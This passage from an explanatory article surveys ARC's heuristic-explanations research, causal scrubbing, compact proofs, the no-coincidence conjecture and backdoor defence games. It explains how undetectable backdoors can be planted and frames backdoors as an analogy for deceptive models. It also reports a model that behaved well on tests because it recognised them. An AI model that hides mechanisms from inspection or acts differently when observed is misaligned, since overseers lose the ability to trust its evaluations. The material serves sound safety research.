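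Christiano and colleagues rejected accuracy for these reasons, and because the choice of D seemed arbitrary, which they consider perhaps the greatest limitation. This problem would remain even if someone found a fast way to compute the weights, since an estimator for neural networks should not depend on an invented population of similar expressions. They still thought that a good estimator should have unpredictable errors, but had no formal version of this principle that satisfied them. They turned to activation modelling, in which an explanation is a probability distribution over a network's activations. This still requires a score, which would have to reward both agreement between neighbouring layers and success in explaining the network's behaviour.

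### Choosing what to explain and which arguments to use

It was obvious what to explain about ARC's circuit because all 256 cases could be checked, but a large network has too many possible inputs to check. One could instead start from a fact established by sampling, such as that a model misbehaves less than once in a million inputs, find the explanation with the lowest total surprise, and see what it implies about the unsampled inputs. For example, the 23-bit explanation would probably still be the best one for the weaker fact that the circuit outputs 1 in at least 99 per cent of cases, and it implies that the circuit always outputs 1.

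But the explanation with the best score may leave out the behaviour that matters most. Suppose a model misbehaves on one input in a million. An explanation that gives only this frequency leaves about 21 bits of surprise over a million inputs. If describing the mechanism behind the misbehaviour takes 100 bits, including it makes the score worse. Over a billion inputs, the same frequency leaves about 21,000 bits of surprise, so including the mechanism can make the score much better. So the number of inputs scored determines which rare behaviours get explained. ARC wants a score that requires detail only where it matters for the behaviour in question. It calls this the problem of capacity allocation, which is much harder for large models.

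Selective evidence is a problem for both the score and the rules. In the square-root example, nine of the twenty digits are 5 or more, and they total 60. Proving only those nine values raises the guess from 90 to 60 + 11 × 4.5 = 109.5, although the true total is 78. All nine proofs are correct, and the estimator handles each one properly. Iterated estimation does not prevent this, because it applies to a given set of arguments regardless of how they were chosen. Anyone who knew that the remaining digits were all 4 or less would estimate them at 2 each, for a total of 82. This is why Xu wanted the estimator to receive the whole record of a search.

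Christiano and colleagues leave open whether the estimator should detect cherry-picked arguments itself or whether a separate measure of quality should reject them. Surprise accounting could provide such a measure, since it would rank a short argument that identifies a pattern above one that works through a long list of favourable terms. This would help in searching for good arguments, but Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that an estimator given cherry-picked ones would still produce skewed estimates.

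The estimates could be checked independently by comparing them with samples of the network's outputs. This would expose an estimate that selective evidence had inflated, provided the behaviour was common enough to appear in the samples. *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in Shallow Review's catalogue of AI safety research, describes ARC's current goal as making predictions about a network's outputs that are certifiably at least as accurate as sampling.

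## How does this differ from mechanistic interpretability and formal verification?

Heuristic explanations draw on two older lines of research. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to explain a network's inner workings in terms people can understand. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal as finding intelligible algorithms that faithfully simplify what the network computes. In formal verification, researchers prove that a system has some property, and a program can check the proof even if nobody could read it.

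Christiano and colleagues hope to combine the advantages of mechanistic interpretability and formal verification. A heuristic argument, like a proof, can be too complicated for anyone to understand as a whole, even if a person could check any single step. It also doesn't have to be certain, just as explanations in interpretability don't.

| | Account people can read | Proof | Heuristic explanation |
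|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what checks it | Researchers, through experiments on the network | A program that verifies every step | A heuristic estimator |
| How large it may be | Small enough for a person to follow | Any length a computer can process | Any length a computer can process, but finding it should scale as well as training does |
| What it guarantees | Nothing beyond what the experiments support | The stated property, under the stated assumptions | A best guess, which a further argument may change |

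Some advocates of verification would rather replace networks than explain them. *Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes extracting the algorithms that networks have learned and rewriting them as ordinary software with proofs of safety. On this view, networks are exceptional at learning, but ordinary software can run a good algorithm just as well once a network has found it. ARC instead tries to explain the network as it is.

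### Causal scrubbing

Interpretability researchers often test an explanation of a neural network by deleting parts of the network. If the explanation is correct, performance should drop when they delete the parts it includes but not when they delete the others. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) generalized these experiments into a procedure that scores any precisely stated hypothesis.

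In one example, a network receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D determines whether at least one of them is. The third number and another part, C, are irrelevant.

The test starts with a random input, such as (5, 6, 7), and works backwards from the output. Under the hypothesis, D should do the same for any input in which at least one of the first two numbers is greater than 3, so the test draws another such input, such as (8, 0, 4). A takes its activation from an input that matches (8, 0, 4) on whether the first number is greater than 3, such as (9, 2, 1). B takes its activation from one that matches on whether the second number is, such as (2, 1, 6), and C from any input at all. The same rule applies inside each part, so the second and third numbers that feed into A also come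 from a random input. The network computes its output from this mixture. If the hypothesis is right, the average loss over many runs should stay close to the original.

Researchers had often set irrelevant activations to zero or to their average. Redwood Research objected that this can disrupt a network merely by giving it unusual values. Using an activation from another input instead keeps the value normal while removing its connection to the current input.

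Redwood tried the method on a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which had learned to check whether brackets balance. It scored each hypothesis on a scale where 100 per cent is the original loss and 0 per cent is the loss after shuffling the correct answers at random. A hypothesis that identified three important attention heads and described how two of them work scored 88 per cent. Describing only the third head instead scored 84 per cent, and describing all three scored 72 per cent, because a more specific hypothesis allows more swaps. Redwood also tested a common account of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences by predicting B after a text such as "A B … A". A simple version scored only 35 per cent, but adding more paths for the information raised this to 86 per cent.

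Redwood took the idea of defeasible reasoning from ARC, and causal scrubbing presumes independence much as a heuristic argument does. Suppose a hypothesis about the earlier circuit with two related gates, a and b, leaves out everything they have in common, so that each gate takes its value from a separate random input. The scrubbed circuit then outputs 1 in about 30/64 of the runs, which matches the estimate from treating the gates as independent. The true fraction is 2/8, so the hypothesis is missing something.

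However, scrubbing reaches 30/64 by running the circuit many times, whereas a heuristic estimator would deduce it from the gates. Scrubbing therefore depends on the available data. It can't test a swap if no other input in the dataset has the required property, and it can't distinguish two features that always occur together. This is a serious limitation for the vault, because a real diamond and a picture of a diamond always occur together in the trusted cases. A hypothesis that confused them would score as well as one that didn't.

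A wrong hypothesis can also score too well. Suppose a network has two sources of harmful noise, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, that always have the same sign. Their sum has a variance of 4. If the hypothesis misses this correlation, scrubbing draws the two from separate inputs, which reduces the variance to 2 and makes the network work better. To counter this, Redwood suggested letting an adversary add true details to a hypothesis until its score fell as far as possible.

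Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers who developed the method, later wrote that its main contribution was a set of negative results, which helped persuade Redwood to give up interpretability. He was also no longer sure what the scores meant, because an explanation that recovered half the performance could be mostly right or useless. He thinks nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of any model beyond toy examples. He recommends judging methods by practical tasks instead, such as detecting measurement tampering.

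### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) investigated whether understanding a network reduces the computation needed to prove things about it. ARC funded the project. The researchers trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

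They found that the models do this with an attention head that gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number 1 below it. The head then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights, so the largest usually dominates.

The simplest proof of a model's accuracy runs the model on all 64⁴ sequences, or about 16.8 million. A much shorter proof uses the model's structure to show that if the model answers correctly on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also answer correctly on more varied ones. Even shorter proofs rely more heavily on the account of how the model works, and assume the worst case for everything it leaves out. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such proof procedures, and measured a proof's length by the amount of arithmetic needed to compute its guarantee.

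| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also simplify the model using the account | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder treatment of the errors | about 2 million | 34.9% |

Some other short proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003 per cent. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be better for models that matched the interpretation more closely. A proof can therefore test an interpretation, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using proofs this way to grade explanations from any source.

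Noise with no apparent structure prevented shorter proofs. The attention weights come from multiplying four matrices. In the product, the tendency to favour larger numbers is about 620 times as strong as the next pattern, so this pattern alone approximates the product with little error. A shorter proof would simplify each matrix before multiplying, which leaves a small error in each. These errors barely build up in the real model, but the proof must assume they combine in the worst possible way. This makes its limit on the total error orders of magnitude too large and its guarantee useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up.

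The Alignment Research Center (ARC) found it encouraging that proofs that gave a good guarantee for their length also gave more insight into why the network was accurate. But the guarantees got worse as the proofs got shorter, so ARC argued against relying on proofs for large networks. To test heuristic explanations as an alternative, Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at ARC, wrote one for the same model. It roughly follows the second proof in the table but estimates the errors instead of bounding them, and its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the guarantees were. Gross and colleagues also suggested heuristic guarantees for typical cases as a way forward.

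The proofs are still useful, because a guarantee of 70 per cent can't turn out to be too high, while a heuristic estimate of 99 per cent can if its author has missed a pattern. Wu's result is only modest evidence that the approach would work on large models, because these models are small enough to run on every input.

Others have since applied proofs to interpretations themselves. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) seeks provable guarantees for automatic methods of finding circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines the simpler, readable networks that researchers sometimes substitute for the original. It argues that an adversary could exploit the fragility of these substitutes to make an interpretation misleading, and that the same analysis helps certify when an interpretation can be trusted.

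### The case for accounts that people can read

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that researchers should still aim to understand networks completely. He compares studying a model's behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and says that someone who opens a real debugger notices many wrong assumptions they didn't know they were making. Gao also expects advanced AI to differ from current models, and thinks people who understand why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working.

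His group's approach is to train networks that are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability.

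One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether quoted text closes with a single or double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the text. Performance on the task held up when everything outside such a circuit was frozen at its average activation, but removing the circuit severely impaired it.

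Another circuit judges how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. Understanding this circuit led Gao and colleagues to a weakness they had not set out to find. They realised that a long list would dilute the average, and confirmed that the model often closed long nested lists wrongly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits in detail, and each took a researcher about a day. Their sparse models are also very inefficient to train, and they doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones. They had not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and had only preliminary results on using sparse models to explain ordinary ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and finds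 that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

Gao wants to judge such work by causal scrubbing or something stricter. He concedes that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, and that his own group used a weaker test than full scrubbing. A commenter on his post doubted that complete understanding was possible. To answer even one question with certainty, a person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the network that could change the answer, and no human can keep track of that much detail. The commenter had once hoped that informal heuristic arguments would be enough, but such arguments are unreliable in practice because networks contain parts that counteract other parts or compensate when a researcher removes one.

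Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had abandoned the goal of complete reverse-engineering in favour of practical problems on which it can measure progress. Its leading example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment in a set of tests because it had become better at recognising them. When researchers subtracted a direction linked to this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. They didn't need to understand the rest of the model to do this. In a July 2025 interview, Wiblin summarises Nanda's position as being that detecting 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time would help, provided that other techniques cover what is missed.

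Christiano sympathizes more with ambitious interpretability, which he calls "quite similar to ARC's agenda" in *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), especially where researchers want explanations reliable enough to train a model against. He still thinks ARC's version is significantly more likely to succeed. Both aim to capture everything a network has learned, but ARC has dropped the requirement that people can read the result. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of tiny test networks, describes ARC's approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not "interpretability".

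Christiano illustrated the difference with a chess program. An explanation of the kind ARC wants would not teach anyone chess, and the word "trying" would never appear in it. But someone could use it to estimate how likely the program was to win a particular game, and the estimate would be lower if the program had decided not to play well. The user has to know which question to ask, whereas someone reading a human-readable explanation may also learn things nobody had thought to ask about. The advantage of ARC's approach is that explanations can grow with the network, because nobody has to read them.

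In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) presents ARC's goal of matching sampling as a practical step towards complete understanding. Christiano acknowledges that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks, and he doesn't think any existing interpretability method can either.

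## Does every surprising behaviour of a computation have an explanation?

According to the no-coincidence principle, if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed the principle in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (2023) to explain why mathematicians are confident of things nobody has proved. For example, nobody has proved that digits other than 0 and 1 keep appearing in π forever. Gowers is sure that they do, because a bias towards 0 and 1 would need a reason, and almost every reason he can imagine would already produce a visible bias in the first million digits. Computers have calculated 62.8 trillion digits, and nobody has found a pattern in them.

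Some apparent coincidences have a reason. The number e^(π√163) is 262537412640768743.99999999999925…, which is within a trillionth of a whole number. It comes so close because it is the sum of two whole numbers, 640320³ and 744, and a series of tiny terms. Gowers doesn't require a reason to be a proof, but he applies the principle only to sufficiently natural statements, and a statement about billions of trained weights is not natural in his sense.

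ARC needs a version of the principle that covers such statements. If a predictor's weights produced consistent pictures of a diamond for no reason, there would be no explanation for mechanistic anomaly detection to check. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi calls the principle the cornerstone of ARC's work but finds it dubious. Christiano, in *Returning to ARC*, thinks it very likely that "all computational phenomena have good explanations". He argues that if simulated billiard balls gather on one side of the table, someone eventually works out why, as people have for essentially every surprising result in mathematics and physics. Neural networks are the exception so far. For example, nobody can predict how often GPT-5.6 will solve simple random maths problems by analysing its weights. Christiano thinks this is only because networks are much more complex than anything people have explained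 before.

Even if Christiano is right, a network's weights can't explain everything. Matolcsi's example is that GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of American history, which is not in the network. The principle therefore applies only to what a network computes, not to the facts about the input data that ARC takes as given.

### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) formulated a precise version of the principle in 2023, and Eric Neyman published it in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). This version concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate turns different inputs into different outputs, so the whole circuit only rearranges the possible strings of bits.

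Let C: {0,1}³ⁿ → {0,1}³ⁿ be a reversible circuit, and let P(C) be the property that no input x ending in n zeros has an output C(x) that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that some polynomial-time algorithm V, which receives C and an advice string π, meets two conditions:

- Whenever P(C) is true, some π of length polynomial in the size of C gives V(C, π) = 1.
- For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no such π exists.

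Neyman suggests building a random circuit from n² layers of n gates, with the wires connected at random. Each gate is chosen at random from the 8! = 40,320 reversible functions of three bits.

Researchers conjecture that deep random circuits of this kind behave like random permutations. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and a random permutation sends each of them to an output ending in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Treating these events as independent, the probability that none of them happens is

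(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For n = 20, about a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros, and by chance about a million of them should produce outputs that also end in 20 zeros. The probability that none do is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰. There are only about 10⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to build a circuit of the size Neyman describes, so almost certainly none of them would have the property by chance alone.

But a circuit that applies a NOT gate to every wire has the property, because it turns final zeros into ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has some structure responsible for it, and that a short string can identify this structure.

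ARC first tried simpler settings, such as the property that an ordinary circuit always outputs 1. V could test this without advice by running the circuit on a few inputs, and many deep random circuits output a constant anyway. In the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC describes an even earlier version about random graphs with far too many triangles, which turned out to be true for uninteresting reasons. The choice of gates matters too. A reader pointed out that a circuit made only of Toffoli gates, which flip one bit if two others are both 1, always maps all zeros to all zeros. No such circuit could have the conjecture's property, so the conjecture would be trivially true.

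### Why V may accept some circuits wrongly

The conjecture allows V to accept some circuits that lack P. If V were allowed no mistakes, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe to be false. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a short, quickly checkable certificate can confirm a "yes", and coNP is the class for which one can confirm a "no". A single offending input confirms that a circuit lacks P, but confirming that it has P requires ruling out all 2²ⁿ possible inputs.

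Neyman shows that confirming P is as hard as any problem in coNP. Any ordinary circuit B with n inputs and one output can be used to build a reversible circuit that takes three n-bit blocks, x, y and z. The reversible circuit leaves all three blocks unchanged if B(x) = 1 and otherwise flips every bit of z. If z is all zeros, the output ends in n zeros exactly when B(x) = 1. The reversible circuit therefore has P exactly when B never outputs 1, and checking that for arbitrary B is coNP-complete.

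Some mistakes also seem unavoidable for any verifier that relies on structure. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Whatever the first n bits are, the same 2ⁿ inputs to the scrambled part end in n zeros, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing an output that does too. The probability that none does is about 1/e, or 37 per cent. V has to accept every circuit of this kind that has P, but these differ from the other 63 per cent only by chance. V therefore has to accept on the basis of the untouched bits, which means wrongly accepting the other 63 per cent too. This barely raises the share of random circuits that V accepts, because hardly any of them leave n bits untouched.

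*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* examines how much the choice of 99 per cent matters. Whether V wrongly accepts C is an NP question, because advice that V accepts, together with an input that violates P, proves the mistake. One can therefore translate C into a second circuit, C′, that lacks P exactly when V wrongly accepts C. A stricter verifier can require advice for both circuits. If C has P, so does C′, and both pass. If V wrongly accepts C, then C′ lacks P, and V may well reject it. Repeating this step could make mistakes as rare as one likes, although the verifier's running time might grow exponentially in the inverse of the permitted error rate.

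The post leans towards the view that the conjecture is false. The stronger version may not make the conjecture less believable, because the argument assumes that V rejects at least some fixed fraction of the translated circuits, and V might accept all of these artificial constructions as structured. An ARC researcher replied that the stronger version seemed plausible in any case.

### What would refute the conjecture

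A refutation would have to show that every polynomial-time V fails, either by missing some circuits with P or by accepting more than 1 per cent of random ones. As *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* points out, this would also prove that NP ≠ coNP, and therefore that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem. Neyman suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because they can't rule out that some circuit has P by luck. A more realistic hope is to find a specific V that seems to work, or to refute the conjecture under an unproved assumption, such as the security of a code.

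Counterexamples are also hard to give. One commenter noted that a proof that every circuit in some infinite family has P could serve as the advice for those circuits. Neyman replied that this rules out only constructive counterexamples, since someone might prove that every V fails without producing the circuits it fails on. A similar argument applies to any efficient random procedure that produces only circuits with P. The advice could record the procedure's random choices, and a verifier designed for that procedure could rerun it with those choices and check that the result matches the circuit.

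The conjecture requires only that suitable advice exists, even if no one can find it, and this matters for the objection from cryptography. Dmitry Vaintrob, who spent about three months at ARC, argues in *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* that a circuit can have a surprising property for a hidden reason. For example, homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data without decrypting it, and someone without the secret key may be unable even to guess why the circuit behaves as it does. In that case, the advice could include the key.

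Even if the conjecture is true, ARC would still have to find the explanation, so a hidden key could defeat its methods. Most cryptographers believe a program can be obfuscated so that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. Mike Winer of ARC proposes recording structure as training adds it to the weights, before it can be hidden.

### Facts that are true for no reason

Results in logic are another reason for doubt, because some true statements have only astronomically long proofs and others have no proof at all. A commenter on Neyman's post argued that most true statements are like this, and that they have no explanation shorter than checking them. ARC replied that an explanation can be a heuristic argument, as with many patterns in number theory, and that V doesn't have to treat π as a proof. The commenter was unconvinced, arguing that any formal system for heuristic arguments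 would have its own blind spots.

Hilton answered that the principle covers only coincidences too unlikely to be the result of selection. Ten bits can specify about a thousand statements. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being true, about ten should be true by luck, with no further reason. A reason is needed only if a statement that takes n bits to specify has a probability far below 2⁻ⁿ. A program that stops after exactly 100 steps doesn't meet this condition, but P does, because it is so unlikely that it should not occur by chance in any circuit. Hilton's condition replaces Gowers's requirement that a statement be natural and removes most of the commenter's examples, but it doesn't show that the remaining cases have reasons.

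Vaintrob describes a harder case, a circuit that always outputs 0 because part of it checks instances of the Riemann hypothesis, and the hypothesis is true. When Vaintrob wrote, nobody had proved the hypothesis, so nobody could prove why the circuit always outputs 0. There must be similar circuits whose behaviour has a reason that can't be proved, so Vaintrob expects any sufficiently ambitious version of the principle to fail. In the conjecture's setting, V might still accept such a circuit because random circuits don't contain number-theory programs.

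This flexibility makes the conjecture more plausible but less useful. V could accept a circuit merely because its proportion of some type of gate is rare among random circuits. Neyman concedes that the advice may not describe structure in any natural sense, and thinks unsatisfying reasons are more likely to make the conjecture true than false. So even if the conjecture is true, ARC may not have the kind of explanation it needs.

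Information theory guarantees one kind of short description. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. If only one circuit in 2ᵏ has some simple property, a program can identify such a circuit by its position in a list of all circuits with that property, which saves about k bits. But making the list would take far too long. Under the conjecture, V can also check the evidence quickly.

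Winer suspects that good advice will be a compressed description that takes running time into account. The game-playing network AlphaZero had no training data, so a short program with the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed determines all its weights. This program is very slow because it has to repeat the training. The advice might therefore be a series of programs, each longer but faster than the last.

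The conjecture has some experimental support. ARC examined small reversible circuits with property P, and Neyman reports that the structure responsible for P was immediately evident. This may not be true of larger circuits, because a small circuit has room for only simple structure. The conjecture is about what happens as circuits grow.

### Random neural networks

Reversible circuits are very different from neural networks. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) investigates when a network with random weights behaves like a random function, meaning that its outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. Without such a baseline, it is hard to say which behaviours are surprising.

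Their networks have n neurons in every layer, no constant terms, and weights drawn from a bell curve with average 0. The weights are scaled so that the signal neither grows nor shrinks from layer to layer. Dunbar and Aaronson rely on a physics-style approximation that ignores effects of order 1/n². They prove that the correlation between the outputs for two different inputs shrinks exponentially with depth if and only if the activation function σ, the simple nonlinear function applied at each neuron, satisfies

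E[σ(z)] = 0

where z follows a bell curve with average 0 and variance 1. The two inputs must not be multiples of each other.

The average matters because of what happens in each layer. If the signals for two inputs have correlation k before a layer, their correlation after it is

c(k) = E[σ(z₁)σ(z₂)] / E[σ(z)²]

where z₁ and z₂ are standard bell-curve variables with correlation k. For k = 0 this equals E[σ(z)]² / E[σ(z)²]. If σ has a nonzero average, even unrelated signals therefore become positively correlated. Dunbar and Aaronson show that repeated layers move the correlation to a single limit, which is 0 only if c(0) = 0.

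The S-shaped function tanh has an average of 0. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, has an average of 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, but subtracting this constant makes the average 0. The table applies the formula to two inputs that start with a correlation of 0.5.

| Activation function | Start | After 1 layer | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| ReLU minus 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

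So similar outputs for very different inputs would be a coincidence in a deep random tanh network, but not in one with plain ReLU.

Dunbar and Aaronson therefore propose a no-coincidence conjecture for random tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs and a depth proportional to log n. The rare property is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made of 1s and −1s gives an output whose n numbers are all negative. The conjecture otherwise matches ARC's version. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether it is true.

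As written, however, the property isn't rare. Each of the n output numbers is negative with probability 1/2, independently of the others, so an input produces an all-negative output with probability 2⁻ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ inputs, so on average one of them does this. If different inputs have nearly independent outputs, about 37 per cent of random networks have the property. V would have to accept them all, which contradicts the requirement that 99 per cent have no acceptable advice. Applying the property to only half of the output numbers would fix this, because an average of 2^(n/2) inputs would then violate it.

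A second gap, which is harder to close, is that the theorem covers a fixed set of inputs as the network gets wider, whereas the conjecture involves exponentially many inputs at once. Dunbar and Aaronson acknowledge that their result gives only polynomially small dependence between outputs, compared with exponentially small dependence for reversible circuits. Networks might have to be exponentially wide to match the circuits.

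As of late 2026, neither conjecture appears to have a published proof or refutation. ARC has not worked directly on its own version for some time, although Neyman wrote that a refutation might lead it to change direction. Since 2025 it has concentrated on the matching sampling principle, which *Competing with sampling* (Alignment Research Center, 2025) presents as a partly formal statement of the belief behind ARC's research. In 2026 Winer wrote that ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial case of finding the structure behind a surprising behaviour and using it to correct an estimate. He would regard continued failure on simple examples as a serious warning sign.

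## Can a mechanism be hidden so well that no inspection finds it?

Even if every surprising behaviour of a network has an explanation, the explanation might be hidden so well that no practical inspection could find it. Researchers can study such hiding through backdoors. Whoever plants a backdoor knows which mechanism is abnormal and which inputs trigger it, so researchers can define success for a detector and prove theorems about detection. Nobody can yet do this for the vault, because tampering has no formal definition.

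The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* uses the same idea to study deceptive models. In the analogy, the original model is one that would cooperate everywhere, the backdoored model is a deceptive one, and the trigger is a clue that training is over. In both cases the two models behave alike on almost all training inputs and differ on the trigger. An attacker builds a backdoor on purpose, but a deceptive model would come from ordinary training, so ARC treats the training process as an adversary. An unrestricted adversary always wins, so the theory has to restrict it, and any particular restriction may be unrealistic.

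### Backdoors that the weights do not reveal

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for judging loan applications. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can get the model to approve any application by changing it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the loan amount.

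They prove that such a backdoor can be undetectable in two senses. One construction adds a mechanism that checks the input for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of the key can produce. Someone who can only query the model cannot feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the original. The other construction is undetectable even to someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to certain simple training methods that start by drawing random numbers. The company runs the method faithfully on the right data, but chooses numbers that contain the backdoor and still look random. No efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from a clean one.

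The defender in these results has to judge the model as a whole. Mechanistic anomaly detection has an easier task because it judges one input at a time, so it can examine the input that contains the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues offer a defence that also works on one input at a time, by averaging the model's answers over randomly altered copies of it. The defender must know roughly how much the attacker changes each input, and an attacker who knows what noise to expect can design a backdoor that still works despite it.

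### The backdoor game

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turn this easier task into a game. Let F be a class of functions that take n bits and return 0 or 1, such as all circuits up to a certain size. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
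2. Chance picks the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f at x*, but the probability that it differs on a random input from D must be at most ε.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input, or f* with x*. The defender should accept the first pair and reject the second.

The defender has the function's full description and can draw more inputs from D, but never sees the other function. Guessing wins half the time. The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

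The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it would pick two functions that differ on only a few inputs and use one of those inputs as the trigger. Either function could then count as the original or the backdoored one, since each is a slightly altered version of the other.

It also matters that the attacker chooses f before seeing x*. Suppose that each function in F returns 1 on a single input and 0 on all others, and that D makes all inputs equally likely. An attacker who saw x* first could choose the f that returns 1 at x*, then choose an f* that returns 1 at some other random input. This would remove a backdoor instead of adding one. Whether the defender received f or f*, the input where the function returns 1 would be unrelated to the input the defender was given, so the defender could only guess. When the attacker has to choose f first, f almost always returns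 0 at x*, so f* has to return 1 there, and the defender can reject whenever the output is 1.

### A defender with unlimited time

How well a defender with unlimited computing time can do depends on the VC dimension of F, which measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number d for which some set of d inputs can receive all 2ᵈ combinations of 0s and 1s from functions in F. For neural networks, it is similar to the number of parameters. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best guaranteed probability of winning, when it is above 1/2, lies between

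1 − 15dε and 1 − (d − 1)ε/2

So the defender wins almost every time if ε is far smaller than 1/d, and not otherwise.

The defender wins by retraining the function. It labels about 1/(5ε) random inputs with the function it received, predicts that function's value on the given input from these examples alone, and repeats this many times with new examples. It rejects if most of the predictions disagree with the function's actual output. Even if the function is f*, at least four-fifths of the sets of examples contain no input on which f and f* differ, so f would have given them the same labels. The majority prediction therefore usually matches the output of the original function, f.

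For example, if d = 1,000 and ε is one in a million, each set has about 200,000 examples. A known learning method then errs at most 0.5 per cent of the time, and the defender wins at least 98.5 per cent of games. No method can guarantee more than about 99.95 per cent, because the attacker can use inputs on which F allows every combination of outputs. If f's outputs on those inputs are random and f* reverses only the output at x*, the two functions look equally random.

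A deceptive model would probably meet the condition on ε. If it differed from a cooperative model much more often than 1/d, the difference would show up during training, which would correct it. But Christiano and colleagues doubt that retraining would expose the deception. Retraining works in the game because new examples are unlikely to include a random trigger, whereas a deceptive model's trigger depends on its own reasoning. Training that produced one deceptive model might also produce another.

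They also analyse a method that averages over functions close to the one received. It needs no retraining from scratch and is almost as good in theory, but it may not help with deception either. The Alignment Research Center worries that many ways of making a model more "normal" would favour deceptive reasoning, because such reasoning is general.

### A defender with limited time

The retraining method takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if the defender can win in polynomial time whenever ε is small enough. They show that every efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable class is efficiently defendable. A class is efficiently PAC learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can use random labelled examples to find a function that is very likely to be nearly right, whichever function in the class produced the labels. The defender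 uses this algorithm to retrain.

Some classes of functions can also be defended even though they can't be learned efficiently. In a class of 2ⁿ random functions, any two almost certainly differ on about half of all inputs. No efficient algorithm can learn them, but the attacker also has no f* close enough to f, so the defender can accept everything. This example is contrived, and Christiano and colleagues had no natural example of a class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. Circuits with few layers are one candidate, but they leave open whether these can be defended efficiently.

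The result for general circuits of polynomial size is negative. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, an efficient procedure that rewrites a circuit without changing what it computes. If two circuits of the same size compute the same function, no polynomial-time test can determine which of them a rewritten version came from.

The attacker also needs a puncturable pseudorandom function. This is a function C_K whose outputs look random to anyone without the key K. Its owner can make a "punctured" key that computes the function everywhere except at x*, where the correct output still looks random. The attacker makes two obfuscated circuits, f and f*. To show that they look alike, the proof compares each with a third obfuscated circuit, f̃, which the attacker never makes:

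- f computes C_K with the full key.
- f̃ uses the punctured key and stores the correct output for x*.
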